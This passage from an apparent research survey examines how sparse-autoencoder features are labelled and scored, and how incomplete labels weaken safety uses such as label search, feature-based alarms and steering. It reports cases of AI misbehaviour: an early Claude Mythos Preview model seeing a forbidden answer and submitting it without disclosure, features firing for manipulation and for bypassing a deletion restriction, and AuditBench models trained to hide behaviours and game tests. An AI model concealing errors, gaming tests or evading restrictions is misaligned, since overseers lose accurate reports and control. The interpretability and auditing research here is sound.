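They take these figures as evidence that revision improves labels. But each feature had one original label and four revised ones, so a revised label would come first 80 percent of the time if all five were equally good. Two results are close to 80 percent and the other is well below it. With GPT-4o mini, the original label came first more often than the label from any single round of revision. The French example shows that revision can correct a bad label, but the totals don't show that it usually does. Comparing the original with only the final revision, on fresh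 texts, would show whether revision usually improves labels.

### Labels with "or", "and" and "not"

Another approach is to describe a feature with a logical formula. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied an image network with photographs in which people had marked 1,105 concepts, such as water, beds and the colour blue. Their program starts with single concepts, joins them with AND, OR and NOT, and keeps the formulas that best match where the neuron is active. If N is the set of image locations where the neuron is active and L is the set where the formula is true, the match is

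IoU = |N ∩ L| / |N ∪ L|,

the size of the overlap divided by the size of the two sets together.

The average match rose from 0.059 with a single concept to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One neuron, which an earlier method had labelled "bullring", has a longer formula that includes baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excludes football fields. "Not" is useful in ordinary labels too, because it shows readers where a tempting generalisation fails.

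An OR formula can list unrelated patterns separately instead of combining them into one phrase, but it still tends to leave out rare ones. The invented feature is an example of this if we count every firing and assume perfect annotations.

| Formula | IoU |
|---|---|
| Recipes | 0.90 |
| Recipes OR legal boilerplate | 0.99 |
| Recipes OR legal boilerplate OR hiding an error | 1.00 |

The last term adds only 0.01, so a search limited to two concepts would omit it. The annotators would also need to have thought of "hiding an error" as a concept. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) lets researchers use concepts outside a fixed set of human annotations, but someone still has to choose them.

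Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 neurons and judged 31 percent to be polysemantic. They looked only at the strongest 0.5 percent of activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* divides a neuron's whole activation range into five bands and finds a formula for each. One neuron's formulas included windmills, closets and amusement parks in different bands. With this method, about 85 percent of 128 neurons were judged polysemantic, although the paper cautions that the judgement is subjective.

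The 85 percent figure may be too high. In the network with only nonnegative activations, 93 percent of neurons had an uninformative formula in the lowest band, often a list of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey". Untrained networks produced the same kind of formula in every band. A formula that fits an untrained network equally well isn't evidence of a learned pattern, so a report should leave it out.

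Longer formulas can score higher merely because of their length. The usual search keeps only a few promising candidates at each step, so it can miss better combinations. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, found that when concepts overlapped, 10 to 40 percent of the formulas from earlier searches were not the best available.

### When one pattern gets several labels

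A method that looks for several patterns can also split one pattern into many. PRISM's five labels for one feature were mostly about units of time. NeuronScope gave a Llama neuron three labels: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. The examples in the neuron's older label include Corvallis, Fort Collins, Pullman and Stillwater, which are all US university towns. "US university towns" may well be a better label than any of the three.

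A list of labels can be both too long and incomplete, as another neuron's was. NeuronScope first produced three broad explanations for it, one of them about calculation, with words such as "compute". After splitting and clustering, the final list had six labels. Five were about comments, symbols or unfinished and faulty code, several of them almost the same, and the sixth was about plus signs in records of code changes. Splitting the code pattern so finely made the list look thorough, but no label covered calculation.

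Words with several meanings cause a similar problem. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard measures of polysemanticity to text containing such words. In the flagged neurons, about 57 percent of the pairs of activating inputs reflected a shared word form rather than two different concepts. If a feature fires on "bank" whether the text is about rivers or money, the right label may be "the word 'bank'".

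A list of seemingly unrelated words can also describe one visual pattern. Mu and Andreas found a neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which they recognised as a detector of vertical rails. The annotations had no word for vertical rails, so the search could only list objects that have them. Of the 88 neurons they judged meaningful, 28 had formulas like this, whose concepts are not obviously related in meaning.

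A researcher can decide whether to merge two labels in three steps.

1. **Check that the groups differ.** *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses a test in which a judge looks for the odd one out among five examples. Here, four examples would come from one label's group and one from the other's. A judge who guesses will be right in about four of 20 trials, and in eight or more only about 3 percent of the time. If the judge does no better than guessing in a reasonable number of trials, merge the labels.
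2. **Test a shared label.** If the groups do differ, try the narrowest phrase that covers both on new inputs that fit neither original label, as with the yellow peppers. Merge the labels if the feature fires on these inputs about as often as on inputs that fit the originals, and keep them apart if it rarely does. If the result is in between, the phrase is probably too broad, and the researcher can narrow it and try again.
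3. **Compare the effects.** Suppress the feature on inputs from each group and see how the model's output changes. If the effects are different, keep both labels even if they passed the second step, because a merged label would hide a difference that matters to the model's behaviour.

Similar effects alone do not justify merging the descriptions of different patterns. The "John" neuron has the same effect in both of its contexts, but readers still need to know about both.

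Suppose the invented feature's labels include "leases" and "privacy policies". A judge could easily tell these apart, so the researcher would test a broader label, "legal boilerplate", on 30 warranty disclaimers. If the feature fired on 27 of them, and at about the same rate on leases and privacy policies, the researcher could replace the two labels with "legal boilerplate".

When one label covers only part of what another covers, the same test shows which to keep. For the Llama neuron, a researcher could try university towns that weren't among its examples, such as Ithaca and Ames, and then towns without a university. If the neuron fires on both, the broader label is right. If it fires only on the university towns, the report should use the narrower label and can add "but not other towns".

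## Scoring a description so that omissions count

The label "legal boilerplate" correctly describes some of the invented feature's firings but leaves out 91 percent of them. This omission lowers a score only if the test includes text from the missing facets and the formula penalizes misses on that text. Several widely used scores meet only one of these conditions.

### What an omission costs under the common scores

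Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced simulation scoring, which correlates predicted activations with real ones, token by token. On random text, an omitted facet lowers the correlation because the prediction is zero where the real activation is high. But random text contains few firings, so researchers usually mix the strongest examples with random ones. Paulo and colleagues note that this "top-and-random" sampling is biased, but researchers use it because it gives steadier scores from a small sample.

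In detection scoring, a language model reads the label and some whole passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. The research group EleutherAI draws five activating passages from each tenth of the activation range, adds 20 random passages that don't activate the feature, and gives the model five passages at a time.

Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens. The judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A label that names the right tokens but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both. If a passage comes from a facet the label omits, the label doesn't help the judge in either test, so both scores fall roughly in proportion to that facet's share of the test passages.

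Tests on generated text, like PRISM's, compare activations on texts written to fit the label with activations on control texts. Nobody writes texts for a facet that the label omits, so the omission barely lowers the score. PRISM's best-of-five score is even more lenient, since it can be high when four of the five labels are wrong.

The table shows the scores that four labels for the invented feature would get from an ideal judge, which predicts a facet's mean activation wherever the label applies and zero elsewhere. The top-and-random column uses the 25 strongest firings and 25 random tokens, and assumes that the feature fires on none of the random tokens, as happens in 78 percent of such draws. The last column assumes that the feature fires on every token that fits the label.

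| Label | Correlation, random tokens | Correlation, top-and-random | Activating passages detected | AUC, generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three facets | 0.976 | Above 0.99 | 100% | Above 0.99 |
| Recipes and legal text | 0.970 | Above 0.99 | 99% | Above 0.99 |
| Recipes | 0.82 | Undefined | 90% | Above 0.99 |
| Legal boilerplate | 0.52 | Above 0.99 | 9% | Above 0.99 |

With top-and-random sampling, "legal boilerplate" scores as well as the complete label. The label "recipes" has no defined correlation in that sample because it predicts zero for every token. Scoring on generated text can't distinguish any of the four labels from the others.

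Detection and correlation on random tokens both give a lower score when a description omits a common facet, but their scores barely change when it omits the error-hiding facet. About 60 percent of the time, EleutherAI's 50 activating passages would include no error-hiding passage, so the omission would not affect the score.

The detection score also depends on how the researcher picks the activating passages. Van der Ben and colleagues use the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and the description "legal boilerplate" would get a perfect score on those. Researchers who report a detection score should therefore say how they picked the passages.

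A difference as small as 0.006 would also be indistinguishable from noise. Van der Ben and colleagues measured the reliability of scores for SAEs from two language models. They used the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when scores reflect lasting differences between features and near 0 when they reflect the conditions of the test. When they drew new examples from the same corpus, the reliability of simulation scores was about zero for both models, and that of detection scores was 0.18 and 0.07. When they only reworded the labels, the reliability of simulation and detection scores was above 0.8, but that of fuzzing scores was 0.24 and 0.27. They conclude that detection is the most stable of the four scores they tested and that nobody should rely on fuzzing alone.

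### Removing and adding parts of a correct label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, propose two tests of the scores themselves. Both start from the list of inputs that fit a neuron's correct label. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the list, and the extra-labels test roughly doubles the list by adding random inputs. A useful score should fall in both cases.

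They illustrate the problem with a neuron that fires on the three pets in a set of six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo). Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that fit the label, and precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that make the neuron fire. IoU is the overlap measure Mu and Andreas used for logical formulas.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
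|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't tell "pet" from "animal", and precision can't tell it from "dog". Only IoU gives "pet" alone the top score.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on image and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90 percent of neurons in every test. The table shows the real-model results for 11 of their 18 scores.

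| Score | Falls when half the label is missing | Falls when the label is doubled | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| AUC, predicting firing from the label | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| AUC, predicting the label from activation | 52.8% | 99.99% | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
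| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off for a positive prediction varies. Only these five scores passed. Cosine similarity has a separate flaw in that adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations can change it greatly.

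Most of the failures come from rare firing. Suppose a feature fires on one input in 1,000, and its label covers all of those inputs plus an equal number on which the feature is silent. The mistakes are only 0.1 percent of the silent inputs, and the AUC for predicting firing falls by half of that, from 1 to 0.9995. Precision falls from 1 to 0.5, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.67.

Tests on generated text have the opposite bias. The researcher knows which texts were written to fit the label, but some of the control texts may fit it too. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the list of fitting texts is therefore incomplete, so researchers choose scores that tolerate omissions from the list, and those scores can't be used to detect a label that is too narrow. They suggest measuring precision on generated text and recall on existing text, then combining the two into an F1 score. Another option is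 to have a model judge whether each text, including the controls, fits the label.

Oikarinen and colleagues treat a polysemantic neuron as one that fires on any of several concepts, so a label that names only one of them is too narrow. The missing-labels test is still easier for a score to pass than a test that omits a real facet, for two reasons. First, it removes inputs from the label at random, including half of the strongest, so even recall measured only on the strongest firings will fall. Omitting a facet with weaker firings, such as recipes, would leave that recall unchanged. Second, it removes half of the label, whereas omitting the error-hiding facet removes only 1 percent of the firings and lowers F1 from 1 to 0.995. That drop counts as a fall in the test but is far too small for a reader to notice. A score that passes both tests is therefore suitable for measuring a label's overall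 fit, but it can still barely change when a rare facet is omitted.

### Random test text and rare features

The choice of test text can hide an omission even when the scoring formula is sound. Zhang and Wang's imagined feature for Socrates and Los Angeles fires on about one token in 10,000. Suppose the label names only Socrates, and a judge uses it to predict whether the feature fires on each of 1,000 random tokens. There is a 90 percent chance that none of the tokens mentions Socrates or Los Angeles. If none does, the judge correctly predicts "does not fire" every time, and the label gets a perfect score, as would a label about any other rare subject.

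Zhang and Wang direct this criticism at tests that measure only whether a feature fired, citing Paulo and colleagues' work as an example. But EleutherAI's version of detection doesn't have this problem, because 50 of its 70 passages activate the feature. If Los Angeles accounted for half of the firings, the judge would miss about 25 of the 50. The criticism does apply to any test that draws all its text at random.

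### DAME

Zhang and Wang propose a different test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME). A unit's dominance on an input is its share of the total activation of all units:

ρᵢ(x) = |aᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |aⱼ(x)|.

They argue that a unit with high average dominance deserves more attention because misreading it distorts more of what the SAE represents. The test has five steps.

1. Calculate each unit's average dominance and discard units that fire in fewer than 80 text sequences. Sort the rest into four quarters by dominance and pick 20 units from each.
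2. For each unit, give the 20 sequences with the strongest activations to a language model. It sees which token activated the unit most, but not how strongly, and writes a label of at most 15 words.
3. Put the next 20 sequences in a high group, the 20 after those in a middle group, and the 20 weakest in a low group.
4. Ask the model 20 questions. Each shows one example from each group, and the model uses the label to rank the three by activation.
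5. Score the unit by how often the model gets the exact order. Guessing would be right one time in six, or about 17 percent.

Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 SAEs and 28,000 units. The most dominant quarter averaged 61.8 percent, compared with 64.1 percent for the rest, and scored lower in 65 percent of the SAEs. The gap is small, but across so many SAEs it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

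The result varied with the SAE's architecture, which determines how it decides which units may fire. In BatchTopK and TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active units, the most dominant quarter scored 5 to 6 points below the average of the other three. In Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, it scored 1 to 2 points above that average, with no statistically significant deficit. Zhang and Wang suggest that their settings for these two types left too many units active at once. Their experiments on artificial data with 128 known concepts support this explanation for JumpReLU, where all 15 SAEs showed a significant deficit in a related measure. The experiments give little support for it in Gated SAEs, where only three of 15 showed such a deficit.

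The evidence from larger models is also mixed. The dominant quarter scored lower in 75 percent of the SAEs tested for Gemma-2-9B, but in only 42 to 50 percent of those for three Qwen3 models. If dominance made no difference, we would expect about 50 percent, so the pattern does not appear in the Qwen3 results.

Several checks make it less likely that the deficit is a simple artefact. It remained when Zhang and Wang compared units that fire about equally often, when they allowed labels of 30 or 60 words, and, on average, when they changed the models that wrote and judged the labels for six SAEs. In that last check, its size ranged from 3 to 19 points. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that such choices affect scores more than the SAE's architecture does. The direction of the average gap is therefore better established than its size.

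### What ranking accuracy measures

DAME tests whether a label predicts how strongly a feature fires. Zhang and Wang created 80 artificial features and wrote two explanations of each, one correct and one that swapped the strong and medium triggers. DAME scored the correct explanation higher for all 80. Tests that only check whether a feature fires scored it higher for at most 22, because both explanations name the same triggers.

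But a label that predicts strength better may cover fewer facets. In the full data for the invented feature, the 60 strongest firings are legal text and the 20 weakest are recipes, so each question would show two legal texts and a recipe. With the label "legal boilerplate", which leaves out recipes, a judge would put the recipe last and guess the order of the other two, for a score of 50 percent. With a label that listed all three facets but not their strengths, every example would fit, so the judge would have to guess the whole order and would be right only 17 percent of the time.

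A low score can therefore come from a polysemantic feature, a poor label, a weak judge, or variation in strength that the label doesn't explain. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that ranking accuracy doesn't measure how many concepts a unit responds to. They also criticise other automated scores because a long label can list several unrelated triggers and still score well. A feature with five meanings can score as highly as a feature with one if the label names all five.

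DAME's 15-word limit is meant to prevent this, but it is not strict enough. The label "Recipes, legal boilerplate and passages about hiding an error from a supervisor" has only 12 words, and labels in one set of tests averaged 23 words despite the limit. A label that lists several triggers and scores well is a success for a feature report, but it isn't evidence that the feature has one meaning.

DAME also excludes the kind of feature in Zhang and Wang's own example. Its first step typically covers 50 batches of 32 sequences with 16 tokens each, or 25,600 tokens. The Socrates and Los Angeles feature would fire two or three times in that many tokens, far short of the required 80 sequences.

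The artificial data provide better evidence that dominant units mix concepts, since no judge is needed. Zhang and Wang measured how consistently a single known concept was present when a unit fired, on a scale where 1 means always and 0 means no more often than chance. Dominant units scored lower, but the gap was only 0.01 to 0.02 and both groups were near 0.1. This supports the direction of the main finding, but also shows that most units in these SAEs were far from having one meaning.

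### Comparing features side by side

Some faults can't be found by testing one feature at a time. *DECODE* presents an interface for finding them. Three researchers with interpretability experience used it to diagnose the 16,384 units of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. They first compared pairs of similar units. In one pair, the first unit fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the second fired only on "state". Each unit's generated explanation fitted it well when read alone. Reading the two together showed that the first unit had an arbitrary exception, since it seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state".

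The usual tests would rarely reveal this, because "state" never appears among the first unit's activating examples and is uncommon in random text. A researcher can look for such exceptions by drawing some of the non-activating test passages from the top examples of similar features.

The experts then looked for explanations that missed a shared spelling pattern or context, and for units with no coherent pattern, which *DECODE* calls noisy. An automated baseline assigned categories using scores alone. On 233 units that at least one expert had examined, it classed 58 percent of the noisy ones as well explained and only 10 percent as noisy. The experts recognised 67 to 87 percent of the noisy units in their sessions. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is sound.

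The experts were not reliable on every category. Each one labelled about 100 units by hand, and a classifier extended those labels to the rest. On a combined measure of accuracy across all five categories, where 1 is perfect, the baseline scored 0.36, individual experts scored 0.37 to 0.41, and the three experts' pooled judgments scored 0.62. One of the paper's authors decided the reference answers with help from a language model, so they are not an independent ground truth.

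*DECODE* has no separate category for polysemantic features, so a unit that fires on both recipes and contracts might be classed as noisy. In the experts' sessions, 43 to 46 percent of all units were classed as noisy, mostly by the classifier. Nobody knows how many of these units respond to a few clear but unrelated patterns, but clustering their examples would be a good way to find out.

The order of reading also mattered. One expert read the machine-written explanations before the examples and later reversed three judgments. The two who read the examples first did not have this problem. People who check a label for omissions should therefore write down the patterns they see in the examples before they read the label.

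### Recall by facet

A direct way to make omissions count is to measure recall separately for each facet. Let pⱼ be the share of facet j, and rⱼ the fraction of its firings that fit the label. With K facets, there are three natural summaries:

- **Recall over firings:** Σ pⱼrⱼ
- **Average facet recall:** (1/K) Σ rⱼ
- **Worst-facet recall:** the smallest rⱼ

| Label for the invented feature | Over firings | Average over facets | Worst facet |
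|---|---|---|---|
| Legal boilerplate | 9% | 33% | 0% |
| Recipes | 90% | 33% | 0% |
| Recipes and legal text | 99% | 67% | 0% |
| All three facets | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For "recipes and legal text", all three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Recall over firings is the right figure for judging how much of the feature's activity on similar text the label accounts for. A researcher can estimate it from a random sample of firings without identifying the facets.

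Average facet recall is better for comparing methods that try to discover patterns, because finding a rare pattern counts as much as finding a common one. However, the score depends on how finely the researcher divides the facets. If recipes were split into soups, cakes and sauces, the same label would cover four of five facets and its average recall would rise from 67 to 80 percent. Researchers should fix the list of facets before scoring any labels.

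A claim that a label covers every known pattern should rest on worst-facet recall. A safety reviewer who wants to rule out a dangerous response needs this figure, or an average that weights facets by the harm an omission could do. Worst-facet recall is poorly suited to comparing incomplete labels, because "recipes" and "recipes and legal text" both score zero.

The worst figure is also sensitive to noise. Suppose a label fits 90 percent of the firings in each of ten facets, and a researcher tests 30 passages per facet. The lowest of the ten results would typically be about 80 percent. The report should give the number of passages next to the percentage.

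To measure recall by facet, a researcher can take, say, 30 passages from each facet, leaving out any used to write the label, and mix in non-activating passages. A judge who doesn't know the facets or activations then decides which passages fit the label. If all 30 from a facet fit, the researcher can say with 95 percent confidence that the label covers at least 90 percent of that facet. Multiplying each facet's recall by its share of firings and adding the results gives recall over firings, so one test provides all three figures.

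None of this reveals a facet that nobody has found. Putting an upper bound on how common such a facet could be still requires a fresh random sample of firings and the rule of three.

### Penalising needless labels

Recall alone would reward a label as broad as "text", which covers every firing. It would also reward a long list of guesses, so the score has to penalize wrong and redundant labels too.

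Researchers can use precision to catch wrong labels, but they need to measure it for each label separately. Suppose someone adds "sonnets" to a correct list for the invented feature, which never fires on sonnets, and sonnets make up 500 of the 10 million tokens. The precision of the whole list falls only from 100 to 99.5 percent, although the precision of "sonnets" is zero.

A redundant label can have perfect precision. "Cake recipes" is true of the feature but covers nothing that "recipes" doesn't. One remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty for every label, so that a label improves the score only if it adds enough recall to outweigh the penalty. Whether labels for rare facets are kept then depends on which measure of recall is used. The table uses a penalty of 0.05 per label.

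| Labels | Recall over firings, minus penalty | Average facet recall, minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Recipes, legal text | **0.89** | 0.57 |
| Recipes, legal text, hiding an error | 0.85 | **0.85** |
| Recipes, legal text, hiding an error, cake recipes | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With recall over firings, naming the error-hiding facet adds only 0.01, so any penalty above 0.01 makes the highest-scoring list leave it out. With average facet recall, naming it adds 0.33, so the penalty can be large enough to remove "cake recipes" without removing "hiding an error".

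## When the omitted pattern matters for safety

A report on the invented feature that mentions only recipes and legal text covers 99 percent of the feature's firings. That is enough for many purposes, but not for three things safety researchers do with such reports: searching them for signs of worrying behaviour, using a feature as an alarm, and strengthening or suppressing a feature to change what a model does. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety, and an incomplete feature report can easily cause it.

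### Searching features by label

An SAE can have 131,000 units, so an auditor who suspects a model of concealing mistakes will search the labels for words such as "hide" or "cover up" rather than read every report. That search will miss the invented feature, because averaging labels it "cooking recipes" and max-selection labels it "legal boilerplate". A label based on a varied set of examples could include "hiding an error from a supervisor", which the search would find. But if the label omits each pattern's share of the firings, the auditor may treat every firing as a sign of concealment, when 99 in 100 are on recipes or contracts.

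Auditors can search for features using inputs instead of labels. Anthropic did this when testing Claude Mythos Preview, as described in the model's system card (April 2026). It built contrasting pairs of texts for concepts such as deception and used them to identify the corresponding SAE features. This method could find the invented feature whatever its label, because the feature fires on passages about hiding an error and not on similar passages about reporting one.

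Labels still matter when auditors interpret which features fire. In one episode, an early version of the model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search query that was too broad, saw the answer and submitted it without disclosing this. Features associated with cheating fired once the answer appeared. No concerning features were active while the model wrote the query, which Anthropic took as a sign that the query was an accident. That inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the labels are complete. If a feature labelled "legal boilerplate" also responded to hiding errors, it would not have counted as concerning, even if it had fired for that reason.

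*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much feature labels help an audit. The researchers trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would rarely admit to. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each tool and submitted ten guesses per run. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs.

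SAE features gave little benefit overall, but they made a large difference for one model, which expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. With each of three other tools, it did so in 14 or 15 of 16.

The agent also failed to use some relevant labels. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The SAE tool showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, which more complete labels would not have fixed.

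One step in the SAE tool could hide a rare facet. A language model judged whether the features active at each position in a text shared a theme, and the tool discarded positions where they didn't, since these were probably noise. If the invented feature fired on a passage about a concealed error, its label, "legal boilerplate", would make the features there seem less likely to share a theme. One wrong label among 50 features would matter little, but several could lead the tool to discard the evidence.

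### Features as alarms

An alarm alerts a reviewer whenever a feature's activation passes a threshold. The table shows how the invented feature would perform as an alarm for concealment on its 10 million tokens.

| Threshold | Alerts | Error-hiding firings caught, of 1,000 | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 54,800 | 841 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 23,800 | 500 | 2.1% |
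| 6 | 11,000 | 159 | 1.4% |
| 8 | 4,500 | 1 | 0.03% |

No threshold raises the last column much above 2 percent. A low threshold includes the recipes, and a high one leaves mostly legal text.

A reviewer who knows the feature as "cooking recipes" would never install this alarm, or would dismiss its alerts. Max-selection could also lead to a bad threshold, because the top examples all have activations above 10.8, where the feature looks cleanest. After seeing a varied set, the reviewer might install the alarm without knowing that about 98 or 99 of every 100 alerts will be false.

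A second check can make such an alarm usable. Suppose a language model reads every alert raised at the lowest threshold and keeps 90 percent of the genuine ones and 5 percent of the rest. That leaves 5,850 alerts, of which 900 (15 percent) are genuine.

When Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview during training, it took the highest activation of each chosen feature on each sampled transcript and flagged transcripts in the top 1 percent relative to a calibration set. An automated pipeline based on Claude then clustered the flagged transcripts. Anthropic removed clusters in which the feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about a concept or writing fiction about it, and staff reviewed the most concerning of the rest. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched for files that would show how its task was scored.

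Reading about deception and practising it involve the same concept, so even a feature with a single meaning would produce these false alarms. Responding to an unrelated pattern as well would add more false alarms and could also raise the threshold. If 5 percent of the calibration transcripts each contained one firing of the invented feature on legal text, a threshold set at the top 1 percent would be an activation of about 8.8. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 firings on error-hiding would exceed that. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of task would keep firings on contracts from raising the threshold for coding sessions and causing concealment there to be missed.

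The system card illustrates features with the examples that activate them most strongly, which may not show what a weaker activation means. A "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" feature fired when the model, which had no tool for deleting files, planned to empty them instead. Anthropic was concerned that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore a restriction that it represents as moral. This concern assumes that the feature means the same thing in a coding session as in its top examples. One could test this by checking whether the feature also fires when the model empties files with permission.

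### Strengthening or suppressing a feature

Steering, which Ferrando and colleagues used to label image features, can also change a model's behaviour. Let h be the model's internal state, a the feature's activation and d the direction that the feature contributes to the SAE's reconstruction of h. Suppressing the feature completely changes h to h − a·d. Strengthening it usually means adding αd, where α is a number the researcher chooses. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, notes that for a small α, the activation u of a later feature changes by about

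α ∇u(h) · d,

where ∇u(h) is the rate at which u changes with each part of h. This rate depends on the context, so the same change can have one effect in a recipe and another in a passage about a concealed mistake.

Suppose a company wants its model to stop giving recipes, so it suppresses a feature labelled "cooking recipes". On average, this changes the model's state more on error-hiding passages, where the activation averages 5, than on recipes, where it averages 4. If the feature helps the model treat concealment as a problem, the company has unknowingly made the model less safe. If the same feature were labelled "legal boilerplate", a company that strengthened it to get better contracts would run a similar risk. With a label based on a varied set, both companies would know to test passages about hidden errors. But a third company that suppressed the feature to reduce concealment couldn't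 tell from such a label that it was changing 90 recipe firings for every error-hiding one.

The direction of such a side effect is hard to predict. Anthropic found that features related to transgressive actions made those actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others. In the latter contexts, the features seemed to make the transgression more salient, which led to caution or refusal. The effects of individual features also often changed during later training, so a report of a feature's effect should name the model version.

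Duan steered 300 SAE features in each of four language models, and measured how consistent each feature's effect was across contexts and how much it disturbed other features. Statistics available before steering, such as how close the feature's direction d is to other features' directions, helped predict both. In GPT-2 small, the features that looked best in advance were both more consistent and less disruptive on new text. In Pythia-70M, only the gain in consistency was clear, and in Llama-3.1-8B, only the reduction in disruption was. Duan did not sort features by their number of facets, so these results don't show how much of the inconsistency comes from mixed meanings.

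*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) provides more direct evidence about labels. One feature in a small Qwen model was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" based on its top examples. Without steering, 87.5 percent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Strengthening the feature moderately made the model answer in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. At the highest strength, the disclaimers disappeared. A feature in a Gemma model produced a cleaner switch, from disclaimers to a collective "we".

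The researchers also found side effects on unrelated tasks. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features did not damage a tomato soup recipe or instructions for changing a tyre, but suppressing all three at once often replaced the content with placeholder text. An automated check found placeholders in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers disturbed the model's state by a similar amount in random directions. The damage therefore came from those features, and testing them one at a time would have missed it.

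Stronger steering can also damage a model's general capabilities. In an earlier study, Anthropic tried steering factors from −20 to 20 and found that capabilities held up between −5 and 5 for every feature it tested, but degraded significantly outside that range. Standard checks can miss this damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that detectors for repetitive or overlong text flagged no problems in some sets of answers whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal.

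### Acting on part of a feature's range

If a feature's facets have different activation ranges, a researcher can suppress one range and leave the others alone. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* introduces NeuronLens, a method that measures a neuron's mean activation μ and standard deviation σ on examples of the target concept. It sets the neuron to zero only when its activation is between μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ, which covers about 99 percent of a bell curve.

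The researchers tried to erase one topic or emotion at a time from Llama-3.2-3B by masking 30 percent of the neurons in its second-to-last layer. The table compares masking those neurons completely with masking only the target's range. Perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, was 7.0 before masking.

| Dataset | Masking | Fall in accuracy on the target (points) | Fall on other categories (points) | Perplexity |
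|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | Whole neuron | 93.4 | 66.0 | 12.8 |
| | Range only | 93.5 | 48.4 | 8.0 |
| Emotions | Whole neuron | 79.5 | 69.6 | 11.6 |
| | Range only | 79.7 | 59.4 | 8.1 |
| Encyclopedia topics | Whole neuron | 99.2 | 91.2 | 12.2 |
| | Range only | 98.6 | 66.3 | 7.9 |

Range masking erased the target just as effectively as whole-neuron masking and did less damage elsewhere, but accuracy on the other categories still fell by about 50 to 65 points. The side effects were much smaller in GPT-2. On encyclopedia topics, its accuracy on other categories fell by 15.4 points with whole-neuron masking and 1.5 with range masking. Range masking also helped with SAE features. In a smaller SAE, masking whole features raised perplexity by 9.5, while masking ranges raised it by 1.0. In a larger SAE, the increases were 6.2 and 0.3.

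For the invented feature, the method would work fairly well on legal text. The range would be 5.5 to 10.5, which includes 99 percent of the legal firings and only 7 percent of the recipes, but also 31 percent of the error-hiding firings. For the error-hiding facet, the range would be 2.5 to 7.5, which includes 93 percent of the recipes, so the method would be little better than suppressing the whole feature. Calculating the range also requires examples of the target concept, so the method can't be used on a facet that nobody has found.

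### Recovering planted triggers

Nobody has a complete list of a real feature's facets, so it is hard to measure how often researchers find the ones that a report omits. One solution is to plant a pattern and see whether people can recover it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to give a chosen wrong answer in response to each of 12 triggers. For example, a fork in the image could make it answer "cicada", so the output neuron for cicadas had two unrelated facets, insects and forks.

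Four of the triggers were small patches added to the image, four were visual styles such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects. The researchers used nine tools to produce images that might reveal each trigger. For each tool, 100 people saw the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. People chose correctly no more than 50 percent of the time overall with any tool, and no tool worked reliably for styles. Images of the ten internal neurons most associated with the wrong answer were less useful than images of the output neuron because they often showed irrelevant features. Combining all nine tools worked best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

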